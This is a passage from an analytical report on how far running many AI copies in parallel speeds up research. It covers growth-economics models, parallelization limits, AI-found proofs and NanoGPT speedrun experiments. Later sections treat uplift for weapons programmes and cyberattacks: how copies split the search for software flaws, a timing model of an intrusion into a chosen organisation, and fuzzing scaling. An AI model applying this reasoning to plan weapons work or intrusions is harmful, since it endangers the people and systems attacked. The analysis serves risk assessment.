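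Human teams with ten times the staff had roughly two to four times the speed or output, which corresponds to a λ between 0.3 and 0.6. If that range held for much larger increases, a thousand times the effort would make a field move 8 to 63 times as fast.

How much AI copies multiply research effort depends on how many people already work in the field. Suppose a field of 10,000 researchers adds 200,000 AI copies, each as productive as one researcher. Its effort rises 21-fold, but if λ is 0.5, its pace rises only 4.6-fold. If a secret project with 20 staff adds the same number of copies, its effort rises about 10,000-fold and its pace about 100-fold. Most of that gain is catching up with the larger field, since the two move at nearly the same pace once both have the copies.

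### A year of intense effort

The last column of the table ignores depletion, which may seem like a mistake. But β makes no difference to how many years of ordinary progress a burst of effort can replace. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds up the equation's progress over time. If effort stays constant for t years, the result is:

A^β = (starting A)^β + β × c × R^λ × t

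Effort and time appear only in the product R^λ × t. One year at 1,000 times the usual effort therefore takes the technology exactly as far as 1,000^λ years at the usual effort, or about 32 years if λ is 0.5. β doesn't affect this equivalence because the field has to get through the same increasingly difficult problems however fast it moves.

This assumes that effort would otherwise have stayed constant. If the number of researchers would have grown by 4% a year anyway, the field would have needed only 24 to 25 years to get as far, so the burst saves less time.

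β does determine how much those 32 years deliver. In this example, a technology is improving at a rate of 10% a year when the one-year burst begins, and λ is 0.5:

| β | Improvement by the end of the burst | Growth rate once effort returns to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12-fold | 6% a year |
| 1 | 4.2-fold | 2.4% a year |
| 3 | 2.2-fold | 1% a year |

With strong depletion, the burst barely doubles the technology's performance, and ordinary effort in the field achieves very little afterward. A government worried about a particular weapon would want to know λ, which determines how much sooner a rival could develop it. β matters more for how far beyond that weapon the rival could go.

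Depletion also makes a fast pace hard to maintain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calculates the research effort needed to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, assuming a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4. Effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold to make progress ten times as fast, then grow by 40% a year to keep up that pace as the easier ideas ran out. By the end of the decade, it would have to be about 620 times its original level.

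### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence of depletion is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. For decades, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up this pace in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Steady progress in farming and medicine had also required a growing research effort. For the economy as a whole, they estimated that the effective number of researchers had risen about 20-fold since 1930 without any lasting acceleration in technological progress.

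These findings imply very different values of β. If researchers never duplicate each other's work (λ = 1), β is about 0.2 for chips, because effort rose 18-fold over some twenty doublings. Each doubling made further progress only about 13% slower for the same effort. Across the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.1. At that value, each doubling of productivity makes further progress more than eight times slower.

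The estimate of β also depends on how researchers measure progress. Chips' value to users has grown less than their number of transistors, so measuring progress by that value would give a larger β from the same history.

Other economists dispute that ideas are getting harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* finds that patents per researcher have been rising at American firms. That would mean something other than a shortage of ideas is holding back growth. But patents are a crude measure of ideas, since a firm can file more of them for smaller advances.

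Another explanation is that a larger research workforce spreads over more products. If the numbers of researchers and products both double, each product gets the same effort as before and improves no faster. Research would then look less productive in national statistics than it is. Someone who put all their AI copies on one weapon would avoid spreading effort this way. Bloom and colleagues studied individual technologies such as chips partly to rule out this explanation, and they still found that progress required more and more researchers.

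Ideas may also run out within one approach while new approaches keep appearing, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Growth could then continue even though each approach gets harder. In that case, whether extra AI copies would help depends on whether they can find a new approach or only work through an existing one.

The dispute over depletion matters less for how much time extra copies save. β cancels out of that comparison, so economists who disagree about depletion could still agree on the speed-up if they agreed on λ.

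### Estimates of duplication

Published estimates of λ, the exponent on research effort, differ widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined them and looked for reasons for the differences. The average was only about 0.2, so doubling research effort would raise the pace by about 15%. The paper also found some evidence of publication bias, so the published estimates may not be a fair sample.

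The average may still be too low for AI copies. Estimates tended to be higher when studies measured research effort by labour, and extra copies are mainly extra labour. They were also higher when studies used instrumental variables, a statistical method for separating the effect of extra research from other changes at the same time. But they were lower in samples of only rich countries, which are the most likely to run a very large AI project.

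People who forecast the effects of AI generally assume much higher values. In an online debate about how fast automated AI companies could progress, one participant used 0.4 and called it about the harshest value they had heard of. At 0.4, multiplying the number of workers by 50 is as useful as making the same workers think about five times as fast. At Sequeira and Neves's average, it is only as useful as making them think a little over twice as fast.

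*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75, which it describes as conservative. It takes the figure from Bloom and colleagues, who assumed it in some of their calculations. The paper also cites some evidence from Charles Jones and John Williams that λ is above 0.5.

One argument for a higher λ applies particularly to AI. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) point out that the most able people tend to become researchers first, so a growing profession has to recruit less able ones. They attribute about half of the apparent duplication to this decline in average ability, and AI copies avoid the decline. If an apparent λ of 0.75 understates the true value for this reason, removing half of its shortfall from 1 gives 0.875, and a thousandfold increase in effort then raises the pace 422-fold instead of 178-fold.

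But copies share blind spots, which would make λ lower for them than for people. Nobody has measured the net effect, so estimates from human researchers could be too high or too low for AI copies.

The highest estimates come from AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) averaged earlier estimates from three areas of the field and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ above 1 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Taken literally, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress nearly 16,000 times as fast.

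Chan and colleagues did not use the estimate that way, and they describe several weaknesses in the data behind it. The original study measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which may miss contributions from neighbouring fields. AI companies were also rapidly adding computing power during those years, so the estimate may credit researchers with gains that depended on more chips.

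### Why history gives only a ratio

Part of the reason for this disagreement is that a long record of steady growth cannot reveal λ and β separately. When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the standard equation reduces to:

growth rate of technology = (λ / β) × growth rate of research effort

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and productivity by 1.25%. λ/β must then be 1.25/4, or about 0.31, but many pairs of values have that ratio:

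| λ | β | Growth with 4% more researchers a year | Pace after a sudden thousandfold increase in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 1.25% a year | 4 times |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 1.25% a year | 178 times |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.25% a year | 1,000 times |

All three pairs fit the past equally well. Researchers may have needed more and more colleagues because they duplicated each other's work, or because the remaining problems were harder. Both explanations are consistent with the same steady growth, but they lead to very different forecasts for a sudden increase in effort.

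Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the same relationship in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to measure the return to AI research, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. The ratio is useful for judging whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration, but it doesn't measure how much time a given number of extra copies would save.

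To separate the two, economists need cases where effort changed suddenly. If a field's effort quadruples overnight and its pace immediately doubles, λ is 0.5, because the field has not had time to use up its easier ideas. Such cases are rare in human research, since training scientists takes years. Wartime projects grew quickly, but they also received more money, better equipment and some of the best scientists from other fields, so it is hard to tell how much of their speed came from the number of people.

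*Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, describes the task as "riddled with difficulties". It calls Bloom and colleagues' method, which divides output growth by input growth, naive and suitable only for rough estimates.

### From a few percent to a thousandfold

Even a perfect estimate of λ from human history might not apply to a thousandfold increase in research effort. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested these models only against growth of a few percent a year. Two equations that agree almost exactly over that range can give very different results outside it.

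*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers an example, crediting Trammell with the idea. Suppose that extra researchers take on the most easily divided work first, so that each further increase leaves less for the next group to do. The paper represents this by making the pace of progress rise with the logarithm of effort. If the logarithmic rule has the same slope as a λ of 0.75 at today's level of effort, then multiplying effort by N multiplies the pace by:

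1 + 0.75 × ln(N)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Leaving depletion out of both rules, they compare as follows:

| Increase in research effort | Pace under the standard rule (λ = 0.75) | Pace under the logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 times | 1.07 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 5.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 times | 178 times | 6.2 times |
| 10 million times | 178,000 times | 13 times |

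Seeing research effort grow by 10% would not be enough to tell which rule is right. The last row uses the paper's conservative estimate of how much research effort could grow in the decade after AI matches human researchers. Under the logarithmic rule, progress would still be 13 times as fast, but the paper concedes that this leaves its case for a century of progress in a decade unclear, especially once depletion slows progress further.

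The standard equation also treats all researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that it implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible. The equation also implies that enough copies of a weak model could replace a strong one. But in the apple-picking model described earlier, no number of copies can find an idea beyond their reach, so λ is useful only for problems the copies can solve.

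Tadepalli's alternative separates the share of research tasks AI can do from how much work it can do on them. As in Benjamin Jones's model, the tasks left to people eventually limit the gain.

### Trammell's limit on parallel research

Trammell, who now heads economics at Epoch AI, objects mainly that the standard equation sets no maximum on how fast a field can move as researchers are added. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots and wants to make them more quickly or cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

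The standard equation, however, sets no limit on how much adding people can speed up research. If the usual team would take a year to double the factory's productivity and λ is 0.5, the equation implies that about 2.8 billion times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. No company could hire that many, but the example shows that the equation leaves out the time each round of work requires.

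Trammell therefore adds *parallelization technology*, the tools and methods that let people or AI agents divide work, do it at the same time and recombine the results. In his model, effective research effort equals whichever is scarcer, the raw effort available or the amount that current parallelization technology can use:

effective effort = the smaller of R and P

Here R is the raw effort and P is the most effort that the field can use at once. Suppose P is 100 times the field's present effort and λ is 0.5. Multiplying effort by 1,000 would then raise the pace of progress only 10-fold, the same as multiplying it by 100, instead of 32-fold. Adding a million more copies would change nothing. Better tools that raised P to 400 times present effort would double the pace, to 20-fold, without any more copies.

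The limit can therefore move. For example, an accurate simulator of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and better robots might let them rebuild it much faster. Trammell gives Anthropic's work on teams of agents as an example of parallelization technology, and Cursor's reorganisation of its agents also fits.

Trammell thinks that research has usually been short of researchers and money, not of ways to use them. If he is right, P has rarely held back progress, so economists can learn almost nothing from past growth about how high P is. They could then estimate λ perfectly from history and still not know where the gains from extra copies would stop.

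He expects a limit in AI research because training runs and experiments contain serial steps, which only faster chips or similar advances can shorten, and because AI researchers have to coordinate their work.

They also couldn't avoid the problem by trying everything at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, each of which can take only two values. It has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions, and storing them all would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

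### Can the limit keep up?

The long-run outcome depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves. Trammell considers a case where AI does all the research needed to improve AI, so better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips.

If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research effort grows, the limit has no effect and the standard forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than effort grows but faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates indefinitely, but less quickly. If it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without continuing to raise it indefinitely.

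Trammell expects automated research to speed up technology greatly in any case. He lists several ways AI could do better than a growing human workforce:

- Each instance could become more intelligent and develop better judgement about what to research, much faster than people can.
- AI models presumably won't leave a leading lab to start a competitor, and some growth models suggest that this would help technology greatly.
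- Developers could eventually make copies think more differently from one another than people do. At present they are much more alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.
- Copies may be much easier to coordinate than people, so switching to them could produce a large one-time rise in how many researchers can work together.

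Only the last two make extra copies more useful. Greater intelligence would speed up research even if the number of copies stayed the same, and a secret weapons programme may already prevent its staff from leaving to join a rival. More varied copies would also depend on future training methods.

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has raised objections to the model. One online commentator who welcomed Trammell's paper thought Davidson's objections were correct about predicting when powerful AI will arrive, but not about how fast progress will be afterwards. The commentator also expects agents that can learn continually and share their internal states directly could overcome most of the coordination problem. These agents would still have to wait for experiments that build on earlier results.

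A larger difficulty is that nobody has measured P for any field. The Fermat and Cursor projects showed that the number of agents that can work together depends on the task and the organisation, so a field probably has many limits that take effect gradually rather than a single sharp P.

### Measuring the gain directly

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as making the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient. Researchers could measure how many agents can work on the problem before extra ones mostly repeat each other's work or get in each other's way, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. Ho and Whitfill (2025) similarly argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* for measuring these effects directly, for instance by giving research teams randomly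 chosen computing budgets.

The experiment has to separate duplication from depletion, because a larger team will use up the easy improvements sooner. It can do this by comparing how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result. If 100 agents reach in one week a level that 10 agents need three weeks to reach, the speed-up is 3, and λ over that range is about 0.48. Both teams have faced the same increasingly difficult problems, so β cancels out. The standard equation assumes that λ doesn't fall as teams grow, and repeating the test with 1,000 and 10,000 agents would show whether that is true.

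Trammell's full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026), suggests a cheaper approach that uses past work on NanoGPT. Programmers have competed to train the model as quickly as possible, each building on earlier improvements. If each improvement works just as well without the earlier ones, different teams could have found them at the same time. If many help only in combination with earlier ones, programmers probably had to find them in order, and more agents would have saved less time.

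Either approach would give much better evidence about AI copies than human history does, but NanoGPT is an unusually favourable case. A computer can test each proposed improvement by training a small model, and the score shows immediately whether it worked. In a field where each test takes weeks in a laboratory, the same thousand agents would probably reach the limit much sooner.

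## How much do parallel copies speed up research that runs entirely on computers?

Mathematics suits large numbers of AI copies better than almost any other research. It needs no laboratory, and once a proof is written in Lean, a computer can check every step. AI research also happens entirely on computers, but researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works, and that takes chips and time.

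### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had settled a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The question, open for about 90 years, was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The agents constructed a flow that breaks down in this way. The question was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

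According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff started groups of agents on every open Millennium problem and on some easier ones on 1 September. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity (internal friction), in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to build on. About 88 hours after the first launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and check it.

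If the Euler group began at the first launch, only about 38 hours were left when it finished. The Euler solution, which only about a hundred agents worked on, would then have been on the critical path for more than half of the calendar time.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes. One instance writing 50 tokens a second would need 82 years to write that much, about 8,200 times the 88 hours the agents took. The actual speed-up was probably much smaller, because agents may have repeated what others had already tried, and nobody knows how much of the text was repetition. If a single agent could have found the proof with 1% of the text, the speed-up would be about 82. The agents also sent 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens, so they seem to have worked separately most of the time.

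People did much of the steering. They chose the problems, had some groups try to prove that flows always stay smooth while others tried to disprove it, and encouraged the groups to take different approaches. Later, they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. The winning group had received this kind of help.

The agents also started from a human strategy. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits it to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built breakdowns by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows. Their construction needed an irregular outside force, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents' main contribution appears to have been overcoming that last obstacle.

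### Was it the number of agents or the model?

OpenAI says the model behind the agents was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and staff switched to a further trained version of it partway through. OpenAI doesn't describe running the same model with fewer agents, so its account can't show how much the number of agents mattered.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working on related problems at the same time. They spent almost a year on them with the help of several AI models, and by 22 August they had a computer-checked solution to one version of the Euler problem. OpenAI's agents solved a different version in about 50 hours. The ratio between a year and two days doesn't measure the speed-up from extra agents, because OpenAI had a newer model and started after hearing a rumour that AI had already solved two Millennium problems,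 which strongly suggested that such problems were within reach.

Other long-standing problems have needed far less computing power. Willison (2026) describes ten proofs that OpenAI produced with an early version of Astra, all on problems where the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. OpenAI said it spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote across all the problems in the September run would cost $15 million at Astra's public price. The Navier–Stokes share would be about $6.5 million, more than 3,000 times the cost of one of the ten proofs. But OpenAI didn't say how many similar attempts on other problems had failed. If nine failed for every one that worked, each proof would have cost up to $20,000, including the failed attempts.

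In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains that the result rules out a class of very large quantum speed-ups on random data, which most experts already doubted. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that its research system used instances of a non-public Anthropic model. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the startup as saying that the system had a complete proof during the third day of the run. This running time doesn't show how much the extra copies contributed. Three days would be remarkable for ten instances, but 10,000 instances would do about 80 years of continuous work in that time.

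A person and a model worked together much more closely on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge wrote that he had found the right setting by combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. His timeline of the advances that led to the proof runs from 6 October to 16 November. Each stage seems to have depended on the one before, so extra copies may have saved little time in finding the main ideas.

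Parallel copies probably saved much more time when writing the proof out for a computer to check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the Lean version is 17 million lines long. At ten tokens a line, a single instance writing 50 tokens a second would need 39 days to write it, even with no reading, thinking or failed attempts. Unless simple programs generated much of the code, many instances must have shared the work.

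OpenAI and Physical Superintelligence used unreleased models, which suggests that model quality mattered a great deal. Anyone with enough money could already run thousands of copies of the public models, and nobody had solved these problems that way. But few people would have spent millions of dollars trying, so the comparison is not conclusive.

### Training a small model faster

Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Such tests take the least computing power on small models. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds.

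AI agents share the credit for four of those records. One agent system noticed that the program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. None of the four records introduced a deep new idea, but neither did most recent human records.

In July 2026, METR compared the cost of agents and people on this contest. It defined an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets, and the person does better on larger ones. Interviews with two prolific contestants suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work, which METR valued at roughly $2,500.

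METR then spent more than $10,000 running agents that started from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested them. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the horizons across all the models ranged only from zero to about $3,000. At $2,500 per 1%, a $3,000 horizon corresponds to a 1.2% improvement, or about 20 hours of a person's work.

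This pattern fits the apple-picking model, in which agents soon run out of improvements they can reach. But METR's estimate of human costs is very rough, and it measured money, not calendar time. Someone in a hurry might pay more for an improvement that agents can find overnight.

Experiments accounted for around 70–90% of the cost of most runs. Even if the agents' thinking had been free, the same budget would have paid for only 1.1 to 1.4 times as much work. METR thought its setup was wasteful and that a better one would cost much less, but did not expect that with a better setup the agents' best improvement would be any larger.

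Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released a simpler version of automated research, called autoresearch, in March 2026. An agent changes the code for training a small model, trains it for five minutes and keeps the change if the model improves. In about two days, the agent tried around 700 changes to one of Karpathy's own programs. About 20 helped, and together they cut training time by about 11%. Each attempt began from the best version so far. Several copies could try different changes at once, but someone would then have to test which of the successful changes work together.

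### Ten thousand experiments

Prime Intellect, which trains models and rents out computing power, gave agents much more of it. Its *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran about 10,000 experiments to compete in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of minutes. Opus got down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the 2,990 in the best human entry at the time.

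The experiments used about 14,000 chip-hours, or 1.4 each. If each ran on eight chips, it took about ten minutes. Roughly 40 chips were in use on average over the two weeks, enough to run five such experiments at a time. A thousand more agents would have had many more ideas, but with the same chips they could still have run only five experiments at a time.

The agents were good at adjusting settings and combining known methods. When Prime Intellect required them to try only new ideas, none of the ideas worked. The agents relied on human contestants for new ideas, and Opus found one of its most important methods only because a restart led it to check the contest's website again. People stepped in about 100 times, often just to check progress but sometimes to correct a misunderstanding of the goal.

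More copies could have removed some delays. GPT-5.5 tried two closely related methods about 74 hours apart. A second copy could have tested the later one immediately. Claude also stopped working for about 22 hours of its first session, waiting for instructions it didn't need.

A later experiment, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, covered 153 runs by 18 models. The agents had no internet access, so they couldn't copy the latest human entries. They started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Each run had eight chips, and the longest lasted more than eight days.

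| Model | Steps after one day | Best result | Days to best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and only 284 more over the rest of the run. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs of a model and continued the one that was ahead after a day. Several copies working separately for a day therefore got only about half as far as one copy working for more than a week. Copies that shared their results might have done better, but Prime Intellect didn't test this.

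Part of the reason is that the best agents had to find some improvements in order. Opus 5 set a record by retesting a setting it had already tried on an older version of the program. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, removed two methods behind its previous record because a later change had made them useless. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that made the program worse separately but better together. Extra copies could have tested more of these pairs at once, but they couldn't have retested an old idea on an improved program before that program existed.

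The runs also suggest that the choice of model matters more than the number of copies. Nearly all the models found the same useful ideas, but the stronger ones tested them more carefully and were less likely to discard a good idea after a single bad result. Fable 5 and Opus 5 stayed ahead when Prime Intellect compared the models' best runs at equal time, number of experiments or tokens. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method.

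Access to other people's work also seems to make a large difference. GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in the May experiment, when it could see public entries, but only to 3,234 without them. The May agents also had more time and chips, so the gap isn't entirely due to the public entries. Still, a secret project that can't exchange ideas with outsiders may lose some of the benefit of extra copies.

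### If AI did all of the research

In these experiments, agents work on a small, well-defined task. To estimate what would happen if AI could replace the whole staff of a leading lab, forecasters have mostly had to ask experts. Forethought interviewed AI researchers about a hypothetical company with 30 AI copies for every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The researchers expected AI progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast.

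With 30 times as many copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, the company in this scenario would do 900 times as much thinking. In the standard growth equation, if 900 times the effort speeds up progress by a factor of 2 to 20, the research exponent, λ, is between about 0.1 and 0.44. If number and speed contributed equally, having 30 times as many copies would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.4 to 4.5. The copies' share is probably smaller, because faster thinking shortens serial steps, which extra copies mostly can't do.

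Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the same changes would produce a 7-fold gain from speed and a further 3-fold gain from numbers. Together these make a 21-fold gain, which is close to the top of the interview range. But these are all expert judgements about a kind of company that has never existed, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Greenblatt and Lifland try to make such judgements easier by comparing three imaginary companies that have the same total computing power but use it over very different lengths of time.

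| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company with more chips. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. Its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so a calendar year is like 50 years of work for them, but with only a fiftieth of the chips available at any moment. They are also as good as the best researchers in the world, while SlowCorp's are only average for a leading lab.

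SlowCorp's 800 researchers would have a week to decide how to use half a billion chips, with almost no time to learn from one experiment before designing the next. Greenblatt and Lifland infer from SlowCorp's poor prospects that AutomatedCorp's are good, and their argument works unless NormalCorp's mix of people and chips is special in some way.

Today's labs may already have a good balance of researchers and chips, because companies choose that mix. A company short of researchers would hire more, and one with idle researchers would buy more chips. If so, moving far from the current balance in either direction could waste resources. The comparison also changes speed, number and ability at once, so it can support a large gain from automation, but it doesn't show that extra copies would produce that gain.

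### Is computing power the limit?

Much of the disagreement is about whether better thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Benjamin Jones's formula, in which θ sets the strength of the bottlenecks, can show how much the answer matters. In this example, thinking and computing power are equally important, and a lab gets 1,000 times as much thinking but no more chips.

| θ | Increase in effective research effort | Largest possible increase, with unlimited thinking |
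|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 3.8 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.6 | 320 times | No limit |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) tried to estimate θ from the spending and staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got very different answers depending on how they measured computing power. When they counted the total computing power available for research, θ was about 0.6, which suggested that researchers could replace chips quite easily. When they measured that computing power relative to the size of the newest models, the result implied that extra thinking would add essentially nothing without more chips.

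The two calculations assume different things about how AI research works. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, then a tenfold improvement in algorithms lets the same chips run ten times as many useful experiments. But if they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the newest ones, and those models keep growing, the number of useful experiments may not increase at all. Whitfill and Wu had only about ten years of data from four companies, so they could not tell which assumption was right.

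Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) were more optimistic about what additional thinking could achieve, arguing that full automation could plausibly make progress in AI software self-reinforcing even without more chips. Better algorithms would reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and automated researchers could choose and design experiments more carefully. The NanoGPT runs partly support this, since the best models made better use of their experiments. However, extra copies of a weaker model probably would not have done so.

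In 2026, Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek looked beyond software at how progress in one technology can speed up others. For example, better AI can help design better chips, which let researchers run more AI experiments. This could ease the shortage of computing power over several years, but a lab that wants a stronger model within months has to use existing chips.

Even with plenty of chips, some experiments have to follow others, so Trammell's limit on parallel research would restrict the gain from extra copies whatever the value of θ.

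### What the labs report

Labs already use many agents in their own research, so their records should eventually provide the best evidence. In October 2026, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*). The company's internal measure of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

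The following month, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that he considered AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both accounts could be true. If further improvements are getting harder to find, AI's help may have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The help may also have grown quickly between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing faster releases instead of faster growth in ability.

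Anthropic has reported larger gains for individual staff. In estimates for its Mythos Preview model, staff thought AI had made them about four times as productive, and the company said they were adding eight times as much code. Anthropic urged caution about the productivity estimate, and lines of code are a poor measure of research. If the fourfold figure is right and research depends equally on thinking and a fixed supply of computing power, overall progress would be only 1.6 times as fast if θ is −1, or twice as fast if θ is 0.

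None of these reports separates the effect of running more agents from the effect of using a better model. When a lab releases a better model internally, it usually starts running more copies too, so its staff can't easily tell which change helped.

### Why faster AI research matters for weapons

Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 in the speedrun suggests that a better model lets every copy achieve more. The same applies to any part of a weapons project that depends on reasoning or writing code.

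People can misuse the results of faster AI research without having sped it up themselves. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than most criminal groups or small states could obtain, but they may be able to pay for access to the finished model, steal it or wait for a downloadable one of similar ability. Suppose a government expects it to take two years to develop a model that could get a small group past its main obstacle. If AI research goes three times as fast, the model arrives in eight months, even if the group runs no extra copies.

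## How much do parallel copies speed up the development of cyberattacks?

A cyberattack often starts from a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's makers didn't intend. The attacker then has to turn the flaw into a working attack and use it on somebody's computers. Extra AI copies can save a lot of time on searching for flaws. They save less time on an operation against a particular victim, and almost none when the attacker has to wait for the victim to do something.

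### Why the search divides well

One copy can search a web browser for flaws while another searches an email server, and neither needs to know what the other has found. Copies can also divide up a large program by starting in different parts of the code. A computer can often confirm a flaw by running the program and checking whether it fails, so the copies don't have to wait for an expert's opinion. And an attacker may need only one usable flaw, whereas Cursor's agents needed thousands of pieces of code to fit together.

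Suppose each attempt to find a flaw takes two hours and has a one in a thousand chance of success. A single copy would need about 83 days on average. A thousand independent copies running at once would need a little over three hours on average, because there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed in the first round. This is more than 600 times faster. Even a million copies would need at least two hours, because each attempt takes that long.

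An attack on one chosen organisation is harder to divide among copies. Inside a network, what an agent finds on one computer often determines where it can go next, so it has to work in order. It may also have to wait for an employee to log in or reply to a message. Suppose an operation would take one agent 30 days: 20 searching for a way in, four doing sequential work inside the network, and six waiting. If a thousand copies divided the search perfectly, the operation would take just over ten days, making it about three times faster. If every copy also worked ten times faster, it would take 6.4 days, including the six days of waiting.

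### What random testing shows

Some of the best measurements of how this kind of search scales come from *fuzzing*, an older technique that feeds a program enormous numbers of partly random inputs and records which ones make it crash. Google had been fuzzing software on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser this way.

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) tested almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time, and found that doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws. In a standard set of 25 programs, each with a known flaw, one machine needed 5 hours and 40 minutes to find the flaws that 512 machines would find in under a minute. But finding additional flaws in a fixed time took many more machines, and each new flaw might require twice as many as the one before.

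In this example, one machine finds 20 flaws in a day, and each doubling of the number of machines adds one more.

| Machines | Time to find the first 20 flaws | Flaws found in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 20 |
| 2 | 12 hours | 21 |
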